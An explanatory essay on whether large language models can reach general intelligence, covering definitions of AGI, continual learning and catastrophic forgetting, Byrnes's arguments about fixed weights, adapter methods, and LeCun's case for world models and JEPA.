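# Can large language models reach general intelligence, and can research be relied on to produce a successor?

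## What is claimed, and what the claims depend on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, and now often images and sound, and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. AI researchers disagree about whether LLMs can develop into AGI, and about how long AGI would take if they cannot.

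The common argument that AGI is far off because LLMs cannot become AGI conflates those two disagreements. Whether LLMs can become AGI is a question about one technology, but how far off AGI is also depends on how fast research moves. Suppose LLMs would reach AGI in year L, and some other approach would reach it in year S. AGI then arrives in whichever year comes first, min(L, S). Someone who is certain that LLMs will never get there can ignore L but still needs an estimate of S. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, rejects the argument on these grounds, granting that LLMs may fail but denying that a long delay follows. A person may also consistently think that LLMs would reach AGI with enough computing power and that this power will take decades to build.

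### How developers make and run an LLM

Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines each token's numbers with those of earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens scored as more relevant. The final layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

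The results depend on the network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each unit influences the next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. During pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. At each token, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Grammar, chemistry and chess openings all help to predict text, so traces of them end up in the weights.

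After pre-training alone, a network continues documents well but answers questions badly. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgments of which answers are better, so that it presents the knowledge it already has in a form users like. More recently, they have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task with a checkable answer, such as a proof or a program, software checks the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pre-training.

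RLVR gives a model only coarse feedback. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described the problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview. A model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution. In the simplest version of the method, the model learns nothing until that solution is scored, and the same score is then used as the training signal for every step.

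After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Everything particular to a user's request sits in the context window, the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. A long contract pasted into the window affects the answers in that conversation but doesn't change the weights. Developers partly work around this limit with a surrounding program that can run a web search or code when the model's output calls for it, and put the result into the window. The program can also save notes to a file and load them later, or fetch relevant passages from a large store of documents, a technique called retrieval. With good notes, an assistant can apply last week's correction this week even though its weights haven't changed.

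Peter Voss argues in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* that using material in the context window does not count as learning, because the material never becomes properly integrated with the model's existing knowledge, and neither long windows nor retrieval updates the model itself in a lasting way. Voss promotes a rival design from the company Aigo, so he has a stake in the answer, but his description of the mechanism is accurate. It leaves open how much of the work people do requires a lasting change in the network, and how much an assistant could do from a well-kept file.

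### Three claims about LLMs

The claim that LLMs will reach AGI can mean two things. One is that scaling alone is enough, so developers can keep much the same method and need only add computation, data and parameters. The other is that the current approach is enough, meaning LLMs plus gradual additions such as tools, longer memory and more reinforcement learning. The opposing claim is that AGI needs a successor approach, a method different enough from today's LLMs that researchers would call it a new paradigm.

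The claim that scaling alone is enough looks weakest, because the field has not relied on scaling alone. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026), a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's site, points out that reasoning models and tool use both arrived after GPT-4, and asks where AI would be if researchers had declared three years earlier that they needed nothing else. But refuting this claim would not show that scaling plus additions will fail. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that "just" scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI, which leaves that possibility open, although he doubts it too, for separate reasons. The same is true when a researcher tells a survey that scaling up today's models will not be enough.

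OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in April 2026 that the question of how far text models can go is settled: "it is going to go to AGI" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He was explaining why OpenAI had closed its video-generation work to concentrate computing power elsewhere. The company's commitment of resources is some evidence of sincerity, but it also gives the company a strong reason to sound certain. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is less sure. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

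One big idea could be seen as a successor to the current approach or as an addition to it. Suppose an LLM is used in a law office by day, and each night a training run folds the day's corrections into its weights, so that it starts the next morning with the lessons in place. An engineer could fairly call this an addition, because the system is still a transformer pre-trained on text, and developers already retrain their models every few months; this one is retrained more often. A critic such as Voss could answer, just as fairly, that fixed weights were the defining flaw of LLMs and that a system without that flaw is something else. The critic could add that frequent retraining tends to damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and that a real cure might take a new theory of learning.

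Google Research has published a method close to this example. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented in October 2026. A model alternates between a "wake" phase of ordinary use and an offline "sleep" phase. During sleep, it moves what it picked up in use into long-term weights, storing new facts in new parameters so that they do not overwrite old ones. It then trains on examples it generates itself. One test used an existing open model with 8 billion parameters, which favours the engineer's description, but the method also has memory blocks that change at different speeds, which favours the critic's.

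A preprint from November 2026 is even harder to classify, because it describes an ordinary LLM editing its own weights, which no ordinary account of how LLMs learn includes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of marked practice problems in mathematics and a workspace with the usual training tools switched off. The model could test itself up to 20 times before submitting an edit. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). This is thin evidence of self-improvement. Each session began again from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and the newspaper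 found no independent replication.

Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact about the first AGI and still disagree about whether LLMs had reached general intelligence. For a forecast, whether the system is called an LLM matters much less than how much researchers still have to discover and how much of the existing hardware, data and software would carry over.

### What counts as AGI

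The answer can depend as much on the definition of AGI as on any experiment. The strictest definitions concern learning. One requires an AGI to learn from as few examples as a person needs and to be at least as reliable as people are at the same task. Voss requires a system to learn "incrementally, in real time, by itself" to do any cognitive task a competent human can do. An LLM with fixed weights fails his test almost by definition, and he half admits this when he says that his thesis depends on what the term means. Anyone who adopts such a standard has good grounds for saying that today's LLMs are not AGI, but has not yet shown that those LLMs will fail to do most people's jobs.

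Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow their standard from psychology. An AGI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, so the totals are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is more useful here, because a model with the same zero and full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90% and would not be AGI, however much useful work it did. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that they are measuring human-level AI and make no direct prediction about automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that their definition does not state whether a system that performs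 only when prompted would qualify.

Other critics reject human intelligence as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Sutskever made a related point when he told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI". People lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning on the job, so he would look for a mind that can learn every occupation. The usual definitions describe one that has already mastered them all.

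Work-based definitions judge a system by its output, regardless of its mechanism. OpenAI's definition requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A stricter version, used in some forecasting surveys, requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This version can take years longer to satisfy, because a single occupation, such as psychotherapy or diplomacy, can delay it, while OpenAI's allows many failures. The looser version also leaves room for disagreement within one company. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a reprinted news article from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's Brockman suggested people may look back on the GPT-6 Astra model as the moment AGI was created. Days earlier, the company's chief executive,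 Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not the AI matches people at everything. A hypothetical system might do most of the world's programming and a large part of its laboratory research, but need thousands of examples to learn each new skill and be mediocre at diplomacy. It would fail the learning definition because it needs so many examples and the 90th-percentile definition because of its diplomacy, yet it could still transform the economy. A laboratory might also build a system that passes every test of AGI but doesn't transform the economy until years later, after costs fall and regulators reach a decision. A government planning for unemployment or an arms race should care mostly about the transformative threshold, and the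 argument that LLMs cannot learn as people do is only indirectly relevant to that threshold.

### Sutskever's age of research

LLM sceptics often cite Sutskever, whose own work did much to start the race to scale. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, in which people tried many ideas, and that roughly 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling. Pre-training gave companies a low-risk way to invest, because they knew more data and computation would produce a better model. But the data are finite, and he does not believe a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore sees the field returning to research, now with big computers.

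Sutskever agrees with much of the sceptics' case. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out" without becoming the system he has in mind, and says that nobody yet knows how to build that system. He thinks the fundamental defect is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Two days after the first press coverage, he qualified his forecast on X, writing that scaling would keep delivering improvements and that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The two statements are consistent if the missing thing is the ability to learn as people do, since models could improve on other tasks without gaining it.

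He doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, but he does not conclude that AGI is remote. In November 2025 he estimated that a system that learns as well as a human might exist in 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045. He also thinks companies using the current approach could earn "stupendous" revenue even if their progress stalled. Because his target is a system that learns like a human, his doubts about LLMs apply much more to the learning definition of AGI than to OpenAI's.

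Sutskever's testimony needs some discounting. He declined to tell Patel his ideas about generalisation, so outsiders cannot check them, and his company, SSI, depends on investors who believe that research will beat scale. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts SSI's reported funding at $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026, citing unnamed AI experts, that SSI appeared to have a model whose weights change while it reads a document. Sutskever has not confirmed this. If the report is right, his candidate for the next paradigm is a language model that updates itself, and the engineer and the critic could disagree about that model too.

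## Learning after training has ended

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argued in March 2026 that what a person gains from years of experience consists of changes to the brain's equivalent of weights, and that a network with fixed weights cannot imitate those changes for long. He was answering people who expect longer context windows and better notes to give LLMs the same gains.

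Continual learning usually means gaining lasting new knowledge and skill during use, without retraining from the start. Byrnes sets a stricter standard, under which the learner must develop new ways of understanding a subject, with later ones building on earlier ones. His model cases are the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error, and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both began with random weights, which an update rule changed repeatedly until the program played well, without any examples of expert play. He also includes a person's 20 years in a new career. An assistant that only records a user's favourite colour in a database has not learned anything by this standard.

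### Why a fixed network might fail to imitate a learner

Suppose engineers record a deep Q network as it learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, from random play to skilled play. They train a transformer to predict each next move in the recording, freeze its weights, and have it play the moves it predicts. It may play well, since the recording contains plenty of skilled moves. Byrnes thinks that over the next ten million moves the transformer would not keep improving to the point of using strategies that appear nowhere in the recording, though the deep Q network might if it went on training.

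Byrnes reasons that training a transformer finds only the closest match among the calculations a transformer can perform, whereas an ideal imitator would search every possible computer program and eventually find the deep Q network's own code, including its update rule. Once the transformer's weights are frozen, anything that changes from one move to the next has to be in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes from its input. Those activations would have to reproduce what happens in a different network while its weights change millions of times, with each change depending on the last. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to run them, and a developer who does so is no longer relying on imitation.

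The same goes for imitating people. An LLM can write like Joe today, and like Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes denies that it can do the month of learning in between, at least in a way that would extend to years spent building a field that nobody has written about. He accepts that material in the context window can substitute for a few learning steps, and so perhaps for what a person learns in a minute, but he doubts that it can do so for long periods. A group of brilliant people sealed away for a century would develop new sciences, but he would not expect any from a sealed data centre of LLMs with fixed weights and very long context windows.

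Byrnes says he is not concluding that LLMs are dumb or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. His argument also excludes systems that repeatedly collect data and retrain an LLM on it, because retraining changes the weights. He doubts that a closed loop of this kind would get useful new concepts into the weights, but he treats that as a separate question. He expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually, so his argument doesn't predict when AGI will arrive.

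### A model that has never met linear algebra

Byrnes often explains his view with a thought experiment. A developer removes every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from an LLM's training text. After training, the developer puts linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asks hard questions whose answers are not in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, and that adding the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed matrices in the 1800s, would not help.

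The concepts are difficult to learn because they depend on each other. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only stretches or shrinks, so that Mv = λv for some number λ. A reader can't understand that definition without knowing what a matrix is and how to multiply one by a vector. A student gets through the book because her brain changes as she works, whereas the LLM's weights stay the same throughout. After a few weeks, she can understand a sentence that once made no sense to her and use it to understand the next one.

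The transformer's design makes this worse by limiting how many sequential steps fit in a single pass. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for the current token and for earlier ones, but no lower layer can use layer 40's output at any position. A longer context therefore lets the network do more work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps is still capped at 96 layers. If working out matrices takes up some of those layers and multiplication takes up more, the network may run out of layers before it reaches eigenvectors. An ordinary LLM avoids the problem because training has already built these concepts into its weights, so its first few layers can turn the word "eigenvector" into a representation that later layers can use.

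Learning by gradual correction has the same structure, since each correction starts from the result of the previous one. A model with more layers can imitate more of these corrections in one pass, but a longer context window does not increase the number.

Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment, and based his prediction on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if understanding comes mainly from training. Some people doing very original work report that LLMs fall back on familiar concepts. Programmers find LLMs least reliable in large private codebases full of connections not documented anywhere on the internet. All of this fits his theory, but it also fits the weaker theory that LLMs can learn concepts from context, though badly.

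### Can written reasoning do the work of changed weights?

The limit of 96 layers applies to one pass, but an LLM makes a new pass for every token it writes. Each token goes back in at the bottom layer, so results from the top reach the lower layers as text. Over 10,000 tokens of written reasoning, a network as deep as GPT-3 could run a chain of 960,000 layers. One of Byrnes's critics describes how this might produce learning. The model works out what a matrix is and writes a short explanation in terms that suit it. On later passes, the early layers process that explanation quickly and store the result, which the model can use for later tokens much as it would use updated weights.

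But each token carries little information from one pass to the next. Choosing one of GPT-3's 50,257 possible tokens conveys less than 16 bits, whereas the list of numbers at the top layer has 12,288 entries. Byrnes adds that the textbooks already contain good explanations of matrices. The model's own reasoning is in effect a longer textbook in the same window, and the model must still process it with the same weights on each new pass.

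Byrnes accepts that an LLM with a scratchpad could in principle carry out any computation by following the steps of a simulated computer, without understanding what the computer was doing. Byrnes and the critic disagree instead about whether any text could let a network that was not trained on eigenvectors use the idea within a single pass. Byrnes says no such text exists. The critic thinks one might exist for some LLM of the near future, but became slightly less confident of this during the exchange.

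Reinforcement learning might teach an LLM to build on its earlier work. If the model had to work on one problem for a very long time, training would reward whatever habits let it do so. It might learn to produce many explanations of a new idea, notice when one isn't helping and try another. The critic concedes that today's models are bad at this, that pre-training may not build the mechanisms it requires, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to develop them. Byrnes extends his claim to this case, since a network trained by reinforcement learning would still have to imitate millions of weight changes while its own weights stayed fixed.

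A small result supports one of the critic's claims, that training affects how well a model uses its context. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models copy a nearby example or apply a rule given in the prompt. About a third of the 17 models preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the answer that followed the rule. Further training on synthetic documents, which contained definitions of certain endings followed by questions about them, shifted models towards the answer that followed the rule. These rules are much smaller than a field of mathematics, so we can infer little about eigenvectors from this result.

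Another reply accepts most of Byrnes's argument but denies that it matters much for AI research. The training data already contains the well-developed concepts of statistics, deep learning and performance engineering, and many improvements to AI may need only new combinations of these. Byrnes says something similar about programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do them without learning anything new. If AI research is mostly a matter of combining existing concepts, an LLM that could never invent a field might still speed up the search for a system that can.

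### Experiments that withhold knowledge

Some of Byrnes's critics believe that researchers have come closer to testing the first half of his argument than he admits. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the learning histories of game-playing agents, and reported that the transformers kept learning with fixed weights. Byrnes objects that researchers in this line of work confuse learning a good strategy from the agent with learning how to learn. He proposes stopping the recording well before the agent reaches its best play, then checking whether the transformer keeps improving past the point where the recording stopped. He has found no paper in which it clearly does.

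For the second half, two projects from 2026 resemble the linear algebra experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when neither digital computers nor programming languages existed. The researchers gave a series of such models some example programs in Python and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

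The models slowly got better at this as they grew, but remained far behind models of the same design trained on the web. Some of that gap comes from scanning errors in the old books used for training, rather than from withheld concepts. In one comparison, models learned only 30% as efficiently from uncorrected scans as from text that people had transcribed. The filtering also let some later text through, and the model can reproduce some details of the Second World War. Most importantly, Levine and colleagues supplied examples of programs but no textbook, so their task was harder than the one Byrnes describes.

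In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) controlled the missing knowledge more tightly. They filtered a collection of web text down to 88 billion tokens of American elementary-school material, removing anything taught above Grade 5 (about age 11), and trained a model with 5 billion weights on it. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, the restricted model answered that it was a cat with two faces.

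They then tried to teach it more advanced mathematics through the context window. For each topic, they wrote three worked solutions by hand and placed them before the question. The solutions changed the style of the model's answers and helped a little on elementary-school problems. On problems above Grade 5 they did not help, and explanations in place of worked solutions had no effect. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 5 billion weights helped somewhat at Grades 6 and 7, where much of the work is still arithmetic, but at Grade 8 all three sizes scored close to zero.

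Byrnes would have predicted that the context window would fail, but Li and colleagues also failed when they tried changing the weights. They trained two versions of the restricted model further with reinforcement learning. The version trained with questions from above Grade 5 did no better on advanced material than the version trained only on elementary questions, although the same advanced questions improved the comparison model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model already produces some of the time, which may explain the result. The experiment shows that knowledge missing from pre-training is hard to add afterwards by the methods they tried. Byrnes's argument requires that changing the weights works where context fails, and the experiment does not show this. The model was also small, with 5 billion weights, and the researchers note that learning from context may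 be weaker at that size.

Tests on leading models gave different results, though they withheld less knowledge from the models. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 long texts containing knowledge that was absent from the models' training data or rare in it. The texts include the laws of a fictional country, the rules of invented games and manuals for new products. Without the relevant text, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% in the hardest category, where the model had to discover a law from experimental data or reason about a simulated environment.

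These figures look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every item on its checklist, and the checklists average 16.6 items. A model that passed each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 17% of tasks (0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17). Real checklist items are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but a model could learn most of what it was given and still score low. Newer models have since replaced all ten that were tested. Most of the benchmark also tests new information built from old concepts, while Byrnes's prediction concerns new concepts. A fictional legal system, for example, still consists of courts, precedents and contracts, which every LLM learned about in training.

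Nobody has yet run his experiment on a large modern LLM with a full set of textbooks. The smaller tests support his claim that examples and short explanations add little when a model lacks the underlying concepts. They cannot show whether this is due to the transformer's design, in which case larger models would have the same limit, or to a weak ability that grows with size and training.

### Why new training damages old skills

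If lasting knowledge has to go into the weights, the obvious way to add more is to keep training them. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Many skills depend on the same weights, so a change that helps with a new task can ruin performance on an old one.

Whether training on a new task damages an old skill depends on the gradients of the two tasks' penalties. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the penalty fastest. Let g_new be the gradient for the new task and g_old the gradient for the old one. A training step on the new task changes the weights by −η·g_new, where η is a small step size, so the penalty on the old task changes by approximately −η(g_old · g_new). If the gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the old skill improves too. If they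 are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the old skill stays about the same. If they point in opposing directions, each step towards the new skill makes the old one worse, and the training procedure doesn't correct the damage because the old examples are no longer in the data.

Most remedies change some part of that formula. Developers can mix old examples in with the new, so that the old gradient also influences each step. They can penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or keep the updated model's predictions close to the original's. They can also leave the original weights unchanged and store new knowledge in additional ones.

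Researchers disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, says forgetting is just as inevitable in modern LLMs and mentions some evidence that larger ones forget more. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that older research misjudged the problem by studying very small networks. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, and pre-training reduces forgetting further. Old knowledge often survives inside a network that seems to have lost it, and retraining only the output layers can bring it back.

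The essay's best evidence is how companies already build LLMs. Each stage of training uses very different data, and the procedure wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. This is a strong argument that forgetting is not a fundamental barrier, but a weaker one that models could learn on the job, because developers choose the data for each stage, smooth the transition between stages and test the result before release. A model that trained on whatever one office sent it would have none of those protections.

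According to the essay, the larger gap is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. LLMs have trained on far more tasks than any mathematician, yet they do not learn an entirely new domain as efficiently or reliably as one might hope. Byrnes makes a similar criticism, but the essay offers a more hopeful view of fixing the problem within the current approach.

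One recent experiment suggests that when a model learns by updating its weights, the order of the material matters, as it does for students. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that a model lacked some of the background that a set of new documents assumed. Supplying that background during further training substantially improved what the model learned from the documents. Material on related topics helped most with recalling facts, while textbook-style lessons on the prerequisites helped most with drawing inferences. A system that learns during use might therefore have to identify the background it lacks and study that first.

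### Notes, adapters and weights that change during use

Products mostly avoid these difficulties by storing notes and documents outside the network. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling such systems further will give results indistinguishable from human learning. In the same article, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that LLMs would still transform the world even if they stayed at roughly their present level, with no continual learning. His claim is about transformative AI, so it could still be true even if Byrnes is completely right.

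A model can use its notes only if they fit in its context window, so a model with years of notes must choose a few. In 2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed a more compact store, which they call a cartridge. Ahead of time, a program generates practice conversations about a set of documents and uses them to train a fixed-size block of numbers. Loading this block gives the model roughly the same predictions as loading the documents. The block sits in the model's working memory like a note, but training sets its values, as it does for weights, so its contents do not have to be expressed in words.

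Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen model. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by W, a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096), so the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, so forgetting is reversible. But such a small addition can't hold a large change in skill. Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, where turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

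Training even a small adapter on each new document takes time. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which removes most of that delay. It uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, which is trained in advance to predict the adapter weights that training on a document would produce. The hypernetwork can then turn a new document into an adapter almost at once, and the model can answer questions about the document without having it in its context window.

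Doc-to-LoRA solves a real engineering problem, but Byrnes denies that it amounts to continual learning in his sense. The method moves into the weights what a model can already learn by reading, so if the model can't understand the linear algebra textbook in its context window, the adapter would presumably store the same confusion. One of his critics suggests that the model could learn a first chapter from context, have it moved into its weights, and then read the second chapter with the first already in place. Each round would give the lower layers concepts they previously lacked, so the limit on serial steps would apply to one chapter at a time rather than to the whole book. It is unclear whether errors would accumulate faster than understanding over hundreds of rounds. Byrnes's argument doesn't settle this, because it concerns models with fixed weights and this system's weights would keep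 changing.

Google Research has tried to design models that keep learning during use. Its Titans architecture, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one. The memory network adjusts its weights during use whenever the input differs sharply from what it predicted. Nested Learning, which followed in November 2025, divides a model into parts that change at different speeds, so that the fast parts can adapt to new input immediately while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. A test model called HOPE, built at sizes from 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks and forgot less.

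Those benchmarks did not measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the method was enough by itself. He later co-developed the wake-and-sleep method of October 2026. That method generates some of its own training examples, which partly addresses another of Liu's objections, that people still have to give these systems neatly prepared data.

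At least one commercial product already learns from use. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has updated the weights of its Composer model with data from real users' sessions, as often as every five hours. Programming suits this approach because many attempts end in a clear success or failure. In most office work, a conversation gives much less indication of what the model should have done, and training on every conversation can damage existing skills as easily as it adds new ones. Cursor's engineers also built and supervise the process. Liu would require a system to gather its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and learn from it without overwriting what it learned before.

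Out of caution, companies might keep the weights in their products fixed for years after their researchers have learned how to change them safely in the laboratory. Hostile users could teach bad behaviour to a model that updated itself after every conversation. Such updates would also undermine safety testing, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out, because the model in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

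Some people at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expected faster progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it looks, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. The most modest solution would combine existing methods, with the model writing notes, retrieving them when they are relevant, and periodically training on the useful ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that cost and technical difficulty may be holding this combination back, since a company would have to update a large model often, and perhaps differently for each customer. Those costs fall as smaller models match the performance of older, larger ones. The essay also raises the possibility that efficient learning depends on a feature of brains, which have no sharp boundary between what they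 are holding in mind and what they have learned. In that case, developers would have to remove the boundary between context and weights.

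## Learning how the physical world works

An LLM that updated its weights every night might still learn about the world mainly from what people write. Yann LeCun thinks this reliance on text is the deeper problem. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

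His case has three premises. Text contains too little information about the world. The method that works for text, generating the next piece of data, fails on continuous and noisy data such as video. And a system cannot plan unless it can predict the consequences of its actions, which he says LLMs cannot do. "So we need world models. I see no alternative," he said in February 2026, in a speech covered by Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. (He also argues that an LLM's errors compound over a long answer, which matters most for long tasks.)

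LeCun usually illustrates the argument with robots and cars. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without any training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours (The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026)). This gap is real, but his examples show that physical skill is hard for every current method, including his own, and not just for LLMs. Waymo's driving software, which is not an LLM, has more than 200 million miles of experience by Transformer's count and still cannot drive everywhere.

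### What a child sees

LeCun estimates that the public text on the internet is about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the visual information a child receives in four years. In July 2026 he concluded from this that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all that text, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

The estimate for the child usually assumes 16,000 waking hours, or 11 hours a day for about four years. It also assumes about 2 million bytes per second, from roughly 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about one byte per second. The total is 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes per second per fibre, which made the total ten times as large.

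Even a reliable total of bytes would measure how much space a recording takes up, not how much anyone can learn from it. One minute of uncompressed high-definition video of a blank wall takes about 11 billion bytes, roughly 2,000 times as many as the complete works of Shakespeare. Most of what a child sees is also repetitive, since each moment looks much like the one before. In text, by contrast, people have summarized what they found worth recording.

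LeCun answers that repetition helps, because a model can learn to predict the hidden part of a scene only if the visible part contains clues to it. This is a good reason to expect that models can learn from video, but it doesn't establish how many bytes of video a model needs to learn as much as it would from one byte of text, and the comparison means little without that number. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still grow up able to do nearly all intellectual work. They learn about the world through touch, hearing and movement, so LeCun could reasonably say that experience of any kind is what matters, but then the estimate for the optic nerve doesn't support his argument.

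The comparison also covers only the text used to train LLMs. Developers can train them on video too, and LeCun notes that 10^14 bytes is about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube. His first premise therefore counts against LLMs only if his second premise, that LLM developers' methods cannot make good use of video, is true.

### Predicting a description instead of a picture

An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens of thousands of them, but no such list exists for the next frame of a video. A simple alternative is to predict the brightness of each pixel and penalise the square of the error, but the prediction that minimises this penalty is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a white ball sits on a ridge against a black background and is equally likely to roll left or right. The best prediction under this penalty is two grey balls, one on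 each side, which will never happen.

LeCun concludes that researchers should abandon generative methods for understanding the real world. Newer video generators weaken that claim, because they produce one possible future instead of an average of them, and the results look convincing. His better objection is that generative models have to produce irrelevant detail. To generate a video of a street, a model must specify how every leaf moves, although nobody could predict this and a driver doesn't need to know it.

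LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the missing data. To train one on video, software first hides parts of a clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe what is there. A second encoder, a slowly changing copy of the first, produces embeddings of the hidden parts. Another network, the predictor, then tries to work out those embeddings from the visible ones. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the penalty

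L = | P(E(visible)) − E′(hidden) |,

where E is the encoder, E′ is its slow copy and P is the predictor. If the embeddings leave out the movement of the leaves, the predictor pays no penalty for failing to predict it.

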